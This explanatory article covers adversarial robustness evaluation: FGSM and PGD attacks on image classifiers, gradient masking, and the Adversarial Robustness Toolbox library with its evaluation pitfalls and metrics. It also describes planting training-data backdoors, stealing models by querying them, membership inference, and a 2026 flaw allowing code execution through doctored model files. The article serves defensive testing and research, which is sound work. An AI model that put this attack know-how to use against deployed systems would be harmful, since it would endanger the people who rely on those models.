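# The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and standard attack libraries in robustness research

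## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual case, an image classifier assigns the altered picture to another class, even though the picture looks the same to a person. To measure how well a model resists such inputs, researchers run an attack program on a set of test images. The model's robust accuracy is the share of those images that it still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD) or a related method, and the program often comes from a shared software library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

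A robust accuracy figure depends on both the model and the attack used to test it. If the attack stops too early or its code has a bug, the figure will be too high, and readers cannot detect the error from the figure alone.

Christian Szegedy and co-workers had drawn attention to adversarial examples in deep networks by 2014, when *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation of them. A linear model scores an input by multiplying each of its n values by a weight and adding the results. If every value moves by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. An image has thousands of values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly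 enough for the same method to work on them. Their linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they shifted every pixel in this way by a quarter of the brightness range.

### Threat models, norms and the perturbation budget

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These three categories come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences. An untargeted attack aims to produce any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims to produce a particular one.

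What the attacker can do comes down, in most of this research, to one number. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change to an input that the attacker is allowed, measured in a stated norm. If δ is the list of changes to the input's values, the two common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to eight brightness levels.

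Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used a budget of 0.5 for models trained on the same photographs to withstand ℓ2 attacks. Results also do not carry over well between budgets in the same norm. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a small experiment on pictures of clothing in which a network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 had 73.0% robust accuracy at that budget and 8.4% at 0.2.

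Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. Someone disguising malware, for instance, can change as much of the program as they like so long as it still runs. Carlini and colleagues still consider norm-bounded attacks useful to study, because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings, although withstanding them doesn't guarantee robustness there.

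The standard assumption about the attacker's knowledge is white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as full access to the network's architecture, its weights and the defence, but not to random numbers that the defence draws at test time. White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradients that PGD uses. A black-box attacker lacks this access and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs.

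Researchers deliberately leave computing time out of the threat model. Athalye and colleagues write that a defence is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example against it takes ten seconds instead of one. Few real attackers could run 100 iterations of an attack but not 1,000. A small iteration budget (the number of update steps an attack may take on each input) therefore saves the researcher computing time but does not limit a real attacker.

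### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a test set has N images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and write f for the model. The true robust accuracy is

$$\rho^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every allowed } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because its definition covers every allowed change to an image, and nobody can try all the changes to an image with thousands of values. An attack tries only a few. If one succeeds, the image is not robust, but if all fail, the attack may still have missed an adversarial example. The measured robust accuracy therefore counts every truly robust image plus any image whose adversarial examples the attack missed, so it is always at least as high as the true figure.

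*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compares a model's average loss at the worst allowed inputs with its average loss at the inputs that a given attack finds, and calls the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. A larger test set makes ordinary test loss more accurate because that estimate is unbiased, but it does not reduce the error from a weak attack, which always makes the model look more robust than it is. Selection makes the problem worse, because a developer who tries twenty variants of a defence and keeps the one with the best measured result may well have kept the one on which the attack works worst. According to *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public ranking of defences, an unsuitable step size or too few iterations are enough to create such a gap.

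An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and occasionally a mathematical proof gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein attacked a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% and had reported 96.38% under their own attack. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered that figure to 93.96%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, and the original figure was at least 2.4 points too high. For most networks, such a proof would take too much computation, so only the upper bound from attacks is available.

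### The fast gradient sign method

Attacks that use gradients start from a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model gives the true label y a lower probability. Its gradient with respect to the input, $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$, holds one entry for each input value and gives the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises. For a small change δ, the loss becomes roughly $L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i$. With each $\delta_i$ confined between −ε and ε, the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ takes the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

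$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. It finds the exact worst allowed input for a two-class linear classifier, but when a network's loss surface is curved, the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss at a distance ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed to be fast rather than optimal, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only attack in an evaluation.

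### Projected gradient descent, line by line

The obvious fix is to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues based *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) on this multi-step attack, started from a random point, and it became the standard test. For an original input x, a step size α and an iteration budget T, the attack runs as follows:

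1. **Random start.** Draw a random change within the perturbation budget and add it to x, which gives $x^0$.
2. **Gradient.** Compute $g = \nabla_x L(x^t, y)$ at the current point.
3. **Step.** For an ℓ∞ budget, move by the sign of the gradient: $z = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. For an ℓ2 budget, move along the gradient scaled to length one: $z = x^t + \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
4. **Projection.** Let $\delta = z - x$ be the total change so far. If it exceeds the budget, pull it back. For ℓ∞, cut every entry of δ off at −ε and ε. For ℓ2, multiply δ by $\min(1, \varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2)$.
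5. **Clipping.** Cut every value of x + δ off at the ends of the valid input range, for example 0 and 1 for pixel brightness. The result is $x^{t+1}$. Go back to line 2 until T steps are done.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) gives the two projection rules. The original input already lies in the valid range, so clipping after projection can only shrink the change and cannot push it back over the budget.

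A restart runs the attack again on the same input from a new random starting point, and the input counts as broken if any run succeeds. Five runs of twenty iterations each take a hundred gradient computations, or two hundred passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes separately. An attack's query budget is the total number of passes it may use on each input.

Users of a library can choose α, T, the number of runs and the loss themselves or leave them at the library's defaults. Auto-PGD (APGD), a later version of the attack, adjusts the step size automatically as it runs. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true label. Uesato and colleagues instead used PGD to reduce a margin, the model's raw score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is easy to follow by hand because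 it turns negative exactly when the model is wrong.

### A worked example with two inputs

Let an input have just two values, and let a and b be the changes that an attacker makes to them. Suppose that the model's margin is

$$m(a,b) = 0.05 - 0.2a + 0.1b - 1.5ab,$$

that the budget is ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, and that both values stay well inside their valid range, so that clipping plays no part. At the origin, the unaltered input, m = 0.05 and the model is right. The attacker wants m below zero.

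The slopes of m are −0.2 − 1.5b in the direction of a and 0.1 − 1.5a in the direction of b. At the origin they are −0.2 and 0.1, so the margin falls if a rises and b drops. FGSM takes the full step and lands at (0.3, −0.3). The last term of m, which is negligible near the origin, adds 0.135 there, and the margin is 0.095. The attack fails and leaves the model further from an error than before. A different step length would also fail, because the margin never drops below 0.035 along this diagonal.

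PGD with a step size of 0.1, started at the origin to keep the arithmetic plain, does this:

| Iteration | Signs of the step (a, b) | Point before projection | Point after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, − | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.035 |
| 2 | +, + | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.01 |
| 3 | +, + | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | −0.045 |
| 4 | +, + | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | −0.08 |
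| 5 | +, + | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | −0.115 |

The first step is a smaller FGSM step. At (0.1, −0.1), the slope in b has changed sign, so the attack starts increasing b, and the model makes an error at the third iteration. Projection first takes effect at the fourth iteration, where it keeps a at 0.3 instead of letting it reach 0.4. The fifth iteration ends at the corner (0.3, 0.3), the worst point in the box for the model.

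A researcher who had allowed only two iterations would have recorded the model as robust on this input. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack succeeds more often. Going from two iterations to four exposes the error, but going from one to two does not, because the model is still right at both points. A plot of the margin, which shrinks from 0.035 to 0.01 between those two points, would have shown that the attack was still making progress.

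An iteration count also means little without the step size, as Croce and Hein stress. With steps of 0.01, the same attack needs 20 iterations to cause an error. With steps of 0.3, it never causes one, because it alternates endlessly between (0.3, −0.3) and the origin. The starting point matters too, which is why random starts and restarts are useful. At (−0.1, −0.2), the model is still right with a margin of 0.02, but a single step of 0.1 from there reaches (−0.2, −0.3), where the margin is −0.03 and the model is wrong.

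### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which seek the worst error within a given perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack instead seeks the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In the example, that perturbation would have a size of just over 0.152 and raise a and b equally. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to sort the attacks it compares.

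A fixed-budget attack gives a success rate at one ε, and robust accuracy is one minus that rate if inputs the model already misclassifies count as successes. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and researchers often summarize these distances by their median, the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Sorting the distances and counting how many exceed each budget also gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε without another run. With PGD, the straightforward way to get the same curve is to run the attack separately for each budget. The upper-bound argument applies to both kinds of attack, since a minimum-norm attack that stops too soon gives distances that are too large and makes the model look more robust than it is.

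### Adversarial training and what Mądry and colleagues measured

The best-known defence uses the attack itself. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one problem inside another,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

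where θ stands for the model's weights and the expectation is an average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

How well adversarial training appears to work depends on the attack used to test it. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this tested the classifier against the same attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets, the networks fitted the narrow set of inputs that one-step attacks produce and showed no robustness against PGD.

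They therefore trained with PGD. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the scale where brightness runs from 0 to 255, and then attacked the finished network with white-box access:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Iterations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. Testing it only with the seven-step attack used in training would have given an accuracy 4.2 points higher, and testing it only with FGSM would have given one 10.3 points higher. The tests on handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3, also varied the number of restarts. Accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 iterations, 91.8% after one run of 100, 90.4% after twenty runs of 40, and 89.3% after twenty runs of 100. Adding restarts lowered accuracy more than lengthening the runs did, but it took much more computation.

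Madry et al. conjectured from experiments like these that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack. They had started it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final loss hardly varied. The restart figures are slightly at odds with this, though even a small difference in loss can separate a right answer from a wrong one. They also released a CIFAR-10 network for others to attack, with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Three years later, Croce and Hein lowered that figure to 44.04% with a set of four different attacks, a modest correction by the standards of the field.

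PGD with 20 iterations is still used as a benchmark. Durgule ran it with three restarts against a network that had no adversarial training and classified 91.6% of clean clothing images correctly. Under attack, the network misclassified all 10,000 images. Among the images for which he recorded each step of the attack, most were misclassified after the first update.

### Gradient masking

PGD depends on informative gradients. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients uninformative, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. In the extreme case, the gradient is exactly zero, and PGD leaves the input at its starting point however many iterations it runs.

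Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so there is no gradient for an attack to follow. The defence's designers built an attack for the encoded inputs, and a CIFAR-10 model with the encoding but no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy against it at ε = 0.031.

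Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence with a slightly different method. They used the real encoding on the forward pass, so the model's outputs were genuine, and replaced it on the backward pass with a similar smooth ramp that has a usable slope. The resulting gradient is slightly inaccurate but good enough for the attack. Accuracy fell to 1% at half the perturbation budget and to 0% at the full budget. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut that to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training reached without the encoding, because training against the weaker attack had made the model robust only to that attack.

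In the designers' own results, adversarial examples transferred from a different model cut the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. This was a sign of masked gradients, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms: a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, random guessing that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks found none, a success rate that stays flat as ε grows, or one that stays below 100% when the attacker may change the input without limit. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

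## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: contents and workings

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is an open-source Python library that began at IBM Research. Its code repository dates from 15 March 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The first versions covered neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Version 1.0, from 2019, added support for decision trees, logistic regression and other classifiers that companies use on tabular data. In July 2020, IBM moved the project to the AI branch of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source software. The developers acknowledge funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on the package's PyPI download page, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*.

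ART has grown a good deal since version 1.0, though by how much depends on how one counts. Nicolae and colleagues' paper on that version listed 17 attacks and nine defences. In April 2024, the project's Linux Foundation site listed 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. The index of ART's documentation has 56 entries just for attacks on a model's inputs, or 47 if one merges versions of the same attack written for different frameworks. Counted the same way, it has 16 defences that preprocess data and nine training procedures, along with several detectors and other tools. The index does not exactly match the current release, since it still includes MXNet, a framework the developers have dropped, and omits two attacks they added in December 2024.

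### Four kinds of threat

Version 1.4 of the toolbox was the first to cover evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference threats in one library. IBM Research announced it in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a few months after the toolbox moved to the Linux Foundation.

Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, and PGD is the standard example. One of ART's defences against them is feature squeezing, which rounds every pixel value to a coarser scale. With three bits per pixel, only eight brightness levels remain, and the rounding removes most small alterations.

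In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, often to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that the model learns alongside its real task. Nicolae and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier that works normally except when a stop sign carries a particular sticker, which makes the model classify it as a speed limit sign. ART includes code for planting backdoors and a defence for finding them, called activation clustering. The defence runs the trained network on all its training examples, records the activations of the last hidden layer and groups them by predicted class. It then compresses the activations in each class and splits them into two clusters. Planted examples tend to form their own cluster because the network uses different features to classify them. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, one of the two clusters for the class "five" contained fours with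 a small dot in the corner. Because the method returns two clusters even when the data are clean, an analyst still has to judge from the clusters' size and separation, or from the images themselves, whether anything is wrong.

An extraction attack steals a model by querying it. Copycat CNN, described in the *art.attacks.extraction* documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), sends inputs to a victim model and trains a copy on the outputs. ART's defences against extraction modify the model's outputs, for instance by rounding the probabilities so that each output reveals less about the model. Copycat CNN uses only the predicted class by default, so rounding does little against it.

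Inference attacks try to learn private information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the data, which could reveal an illness if the model was trained on patient records. Other inference attacks guess a missing field, such as a salary, or reconstruct a typical training example. One defense is differentially private training, which adds enough noise that no single record has much influence on the model. ART does not include this but works with a separate IBM library that does. IBM Research tried membership inference on a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, and found that private training made the attack less successful. With the stronger of two privacy settings, the forest still classified 79% of the test records correctly.

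### One interface for many frameworks

ART's attacks do not work on a model directly. The user first puts the model in a wrapper, a Python object with the same functions whichever framework the model comes from. For n inputs and K classes, three functions matter most:

- `predict(x)` returns an n × K table of class scores, either probabilities or the raw scores behind them.
- `loss_gradient(x, y)` returns the gradient of the loss with respect to every value of every input.
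- `class_gradient(x)` returns a separate gradient for each class score, and therefore K times as many numbers as the loss gradient.

PGD needs only the loss gradient. DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, needs the class gradients. At each step it treats the network as linear and estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class k as

$$\frac{|Z_k - Z_c|}{\|\nabla Z_k - \nabla Z_c\|_2},$$

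where Z stands for the raw scores and c for the original class. It then moves to the nearest boundary and repeats the calculation there. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, uses nothing except predicted classes, so it can run on a wrapper around any Python function that returns them.

The shared interface saves developers a lot of work, because they write each attack once and one wrapper for each framework. Without it, fifty attacks and ten frameworks could require up to 500 separate programs. Researchers can also change the threat model by changing only the wrapper. One of ART's wrappers replaces the true gradients with estimates from repeated queries, which turns a white-box attack into a black-box one. Another averages predictions and gradients over many random transformations of the input. An attacker needs these averages against a defence that randomizes its inputs, because the gradient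 for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next.

This uniformity has limits. A decision tree has no useful gradient, so PGD cannot run on it, and ART has a special attack that uses the tree's branches. PGD exists as a general class and in separate versions for NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow, presumably to avoid converting data at every step. Two people who report using "PGD from ART" may therefore have run different code.

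### A PGD evaluation from wrapped model to robust accuracy

For a CIFAR-10 classifier written in PyTorch, an evaluation can be this short:

```python
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model, loss=loss_fn, input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0, 1), preprocessing=(mean, std))

clean = np.mean(np.argmax(classifier.predict(x_test), axis=1) == y_test)

attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
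    classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255,
    max_iter=100, num_random_init=5, batch_size=128)
x_adv = attack.generate(x_test, y_test)

robust = np.mean(np.argmax(classifier.predict(x_adv), axis=1) == y_test)
```

The first statement wraps the model, and the second measures its accuracy on unaltered images. The attack object holds the perturbation budget, the step size, the maximum number of iterations and the number of random starts. `generate` returns the altered images, and the last line compares the model's predictions for them with the true labels. Any setting the user omits takes a default value. By default, PGD starts from the original image instead of a random point.

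`clip_values` sets the lowest and highest values that a pixel may have. HEART-library's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a guide to a US defence testing package built on ART, notes that the perturbation budget, `eps`, must be on the same scale. If the images run from 0 to 255 and the researcher leaves `eps` at 8/255, the attacker can change each pixel by only about three hundredths of one brightness level, and almost any model will look robust. Conversely, an `eps` of 8 on images that run from 0 to 1 lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

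Wrong clip values distort the result in a different way. If the images run from 0 to 1 and the wrapper's range is 0 to 255, the attack can push pixel values above the valid maximum. The measured accuracy is then not necessarily an upper bound on robust accuracy, because some of the errors come from images that the threat model forbids. If the images run from 0 to 255 and the wrapper's range is 0 to 1, clipping lowers nearly every pixel value regardless of the gradient, so the result is not a useful measure of robustness.

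Many networks expect images normalized by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. If the researcher gives the wrapper these two numbers, it normalizes the images before each prediction and computes gradients through the normalization, so the attack budget applies to the original pixel values. If the researcher normalizes the images beforehand instead, the budget applies to the normalized values. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 to a normalized value changes the pixel by only 2/255, a quarter of the intended budget. Clean accuracy stays the same, so checking it won't reveal this mistake. Normalizing the images twice, the other common mistake, usually lowers clean accuracy enough to notice.

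The second argument of `generate`, which holds the labels, is optional. Without it, an untargeted attack in ART uses the model's own prediction as the label and moves the image away from that prediction. This makes no difference if the model classifies the image correctly, but if the model gets it wrong, the attack moves the image away from a wrong answer and may bring it to the right one.

Suppose a model classifies 870 of 1,000 images correctly, and still classifies 450 of these correctly after the attack. If the attack accidentally causes the model to classify 20 of the other 130 correctly, the last line of the program gives 47.0% instead of 45.0%. A researcher can avoid this error by counting an image as robust only if the model is right both before and after the attack.

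Nicolae and colleagues advise against supplying true labels in untargeted attacks because of label leaking. An attack that uses the true label can leave a trace of it in the altered image, and a model trained on such images may learn to use that trace. This mainly affects models trained on one-step attacks. In an ordinary PGD evaluation, the attacker knows the true label and the formula of Mądry and colleagues uses it, so there is a good case for passing the labels. In a targeted attack, however, the label argument specifies the class the attacker wants, so passing the true labels makes the attack push images toward their correct classes.

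ART processes images in batches to save time and memory. Batch size should not affect the outcome, but it can if the network is still in training mode. Many networks contain batch normalization, which in that mode rescales each image's signals using averages over the whole batch, so the gradient for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

Batch size also affects gradients through the loss function. PyTorch's cross-entropy loss normally averages over the batch, which makes each image's gradient 128 times smaller in a batch of 128. This is harmless for PGD with an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, which uses only the gradient's sign or direction, but an attack that used the gradient's length would take much shorter steps. The wrapper example in HEART-library avoids the problem by summing the losses instead of averaging them.

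The number of test images also affects how precisely robust accuracy is measured. An official ART notebook uses 100 images for a quick demonstration. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error with 100 images is five percentage points, more than the difference in accuracy between the 7-step and 20-step attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

ART has a partial check for mistakes of this sort. According to a changelog reproduced by Safety CLI, a software-security service, the developers changed PGD to accept a budget of zero so that users could verify their set-ups. An attack with a budget of zero can't alter the images, so the measured accuracy should exactly match the clean accuracy. The check won't catch a budget on the wrong scale, because zero is the same on every scale. The simplest way to catch that mistake is to subtract the original images from the altered ones and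 look at the largest difference in ordinary pixel units.

### Where ART departs from the original attacks

An attack in a library is somebody's rewriting of an attack in a paper. Nicolae and colleagues record several places where their version differs.

The most substantial concerns the Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For an original image x, its ℓ2 version looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes

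$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x').$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second is positive until the model makes the desired error by a chosen margin, then zero. The constant c sets their relative weight. If c is too small, the best solution stays near x and causes no error. If c is too large, the attack causes an error but changes x more than necessary. The attack solves the problem repeatedly, halving or enlarging c each time, and keeps the smallest successful change.

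The original code minimized the objective with Adam, an optimizer that sets the step for each pixel from running averages of earlier gradients. ART uses plain gradient descent with a line search. At each iteration, it tries halving and doubling the step, up to set limits, and keeps a step that lowers the objective. Every trial needs another prediction from the model, so 100 iterations in ART use a different number of queries than 100 in the original code. Nicolae and colleagues' paper describes the software and has no experiments, so it does not test whether the change makes the attack weaker. Cinà and colleagues later compared ART's attacks with other libraries' versions.

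ART's ℓ∞ version of the attack is a fixed-budget attack with an ε that the user supplies, whereas the original is a minimum-norm attack. The developers chose a fixed budget because the original takes more computation and does not guarantee that the change stays below ε. Although the two attacks share a name, their results are not directly comparable.

Several smaller differences also affect what a result means:

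| Attack | Original form | Form in ART |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Aims at the class that the model finds least likely | Aims at any wrong class by default; PGD without a random start |
| DeepFool | Mainly ℓ2, with variants for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | ℓ2 only in version 1.0 |
| Spatial transformation | Rotates and shifts images to cause errors | One rotation and shift for all the images in a call |
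| AutoAttack | Two forms of APGD, FAB and Square Attack | PGD, two forms of APGD, DeepFool and Square Attack |

The spatial transformation attack applies the same rotation to all the images, so an image may survive only because the rotation that would have fooled the model on it worked less well on the others. A separate search for each image would be at least as strong. The last row comes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to lower many published robustness figures, and it is useful as a benchmark because everybody runs the same four. ART's default set replaces FAB with DeepFool, another minimum-norm attack, and adds PGD, so its results are not directly comparable with those from the original.

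ART also has to handle defences that have no useful gradient. Feature squeezing with three bits replaces a pixel value x by ⌊7x⌋/7, where the brackets mean rounding down. As with thermometer encoding, most small changes to a pixel have no effect. But a pixel at 0.70 becomes 4/7, and if the attacker first adds 8/255, it becomes 5/7, a jump more than four times the size of the added change. An attacker can exploit such jumps, even though the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

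Each preprocessing defence in ART comes with a function that supplies a gradient, or an approximation where no useful one exists. The simplest approximation passes the gradient through unchanged, as if the defence weren't there. Athalye and colleagues used the same principle to break thermometer encoding. ART uses these functions only if the user gives the defence to the wrapper. If a defence that rounds its input is instead part of the model's own code, PyTorch returns a gradient of zero and PGD makes no progress. An attack that uses an approximate gradient may also fail only because the approximation is poor for that defence.

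### What the metrics measure

The program above computes robust accuracy from predictions. ART's metrics module has other measures, and three of them date from version 1.0.

Empirical robustness is the average size of the change that an attack needed, relative to the size of the input. If I is the set of images on which the attack succeeded and $\delta_i$ the change to image $x_i$, then

$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{\|\delta_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}.$$

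Empirical robustness leaves out every image on which the attack failed, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack breaks one model on a single image out of 100, with a change of 1%, and another model on all 100 images, with changes of 2%. The first model has an empirical robustness of 0.01 and the second 0.02, so the model that failed every time has the better score. Readers therefore need the success rate as well. The metric also depends on the attack. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* documentation equates it with the minimal perturbation for a successful attack, which is correct only if the attack finds that minimum. PGD does not minimize the perturbation and often ends near the edge of its budget, where the metric mostly reflects the ε that the user chose.

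Loss sensitivity, which is computed without running an attack, is the average length of the loss gradient over the test images. A small value is supposed to indicate a smooth model that small input changes affect little, but a developer can lower it without making the model any more robust. In a two-class model with margin m, the cross-entropy loss has a gradient of length $(1-p)\,\|\nabla m\|$, where p is the probability of the true class. For an image with a margin of 1, p is 0.73. Multiplying the model's raw scores by ten changes none of its decisions or adversarial examples, but it raises p to 0.99995. Although $\|\nabla m\|$ grows tenfold, the loss gradient becomes almost 600 times shorter. Gradient masking also lowers the metric. Loss sensitivity therefore describes the gradients that a gradient attack relies on, but gives very little information about whether adversarial examples exist.

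CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates a distance around an image within which no adversarial example exists. If the model's margin at the image is m and the margin's slope never exceeds μ, an attacker must move at least m/μ to bring the margin to zero. The largest slope is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling many points within a radius R of the image and computing the margin's slope at each. It keeps the largest slope from each batch of samples, fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima, and takes the fitted upper limit as μ. The score is m/μ or R, whichever is smaller. For an untargeted attack, CLEVER repeats the calculation for each wrong class and uses the lowest score.

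The two-input model from the earlier PGD example shows how this works and how it can fail. Its margin at the origin was 0.05, and the smallest change that caused an error was just over 0.152 in the ℓ∞ norm. For that norm, the slope is measured by adding the absolute slopes in the two directions, $|{-0.2}-1.5b| + |0.1-1.5a|$. Its maximum over the box of radius 0.3 is 1.2, at the corner where a = −0.3 and b = 0.3. That gives a safe distance of 0.05/1.2, or about 0.042, which is correct but only a little over a quarter of the true value. At the origin the slope is only 0.3, so an estimate based on nearby points would give 0.05/0.3, or about 0.167, which is larger than the smallest change that causes an error.

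A CLEVER score only estimates the kind of lower bound that a proof would give. In a real network with thousands of inputs, random samples can easily miss the steepest region. If a defence masks gradients, every sampled slope may be close to zero, and the score rises to its ceiling R. ART contains a method that gives guarantees, but it applies to ensembles of decision trees, whose finite number of branches makes it possible to bound the effect of every allowed change.

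### Releases, maintenance and the 2026 vulnerability

Version 1.20.0, from 2025, added support for recent versions of YOLO, a family of programs that locate objects in images, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. It also added the GREAT Score, a metric that uses a generative model to assess a classifier's overall robustness instead of assessing it image by image. The release removed support for MXNet and TensorFlow 1, along with the attacks that existed only for them.

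Version 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, was still the latest in June 2026, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Work on the code has been sparse since that release. Beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) dates the last commit to 13 November 2025, while Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* dates the last code upload to 12 December. Both dates may be right, since code can be uploaded without being added to the main version.

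Beam classifies the project as "dying", while the Linux Foundation's dashboard, LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, lists it as active but gives it a health score of 43 out of 65, mainly because development is slow. Three maintainers can approve changes, and the median response time to a query is 30 days. Beam's label seems too strong for a library with nearly 28,000 downloads a month, even if automated systems account for many of them. However, the maintainers may not fix a fault in an attack quickly.

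More than a third of recent downloads were of versions older than 1.20.1. This matters for published results because Nicolae and colleagues promise consistent benchmark results only while the first two parts of the version number stay the same. They ask researchers to report those parts, with good reason, since defaults can change. According to the changelog, the developers changed the default for the JPEG defence, which compresses an image to remove small alterations, so that it also acts when the model makes predictions. A script that relied on the default could therefore have tested a model without its defence before an upgrade and with it afterwards.

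A security flaw in ART that became public in May 2026 affects all versions up to 1.20.1, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The flaw is in a component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs on clusters of servers. The component uses a PyTorch function to load a model's weights from a file. That function can also rebuild arbitrary Python objects, and the component does not turn on the option that restricts it to weights. An attacker who can place a doctored file where the pipeline looks for its model can therefore run any code on the machine that performs the evaluation.

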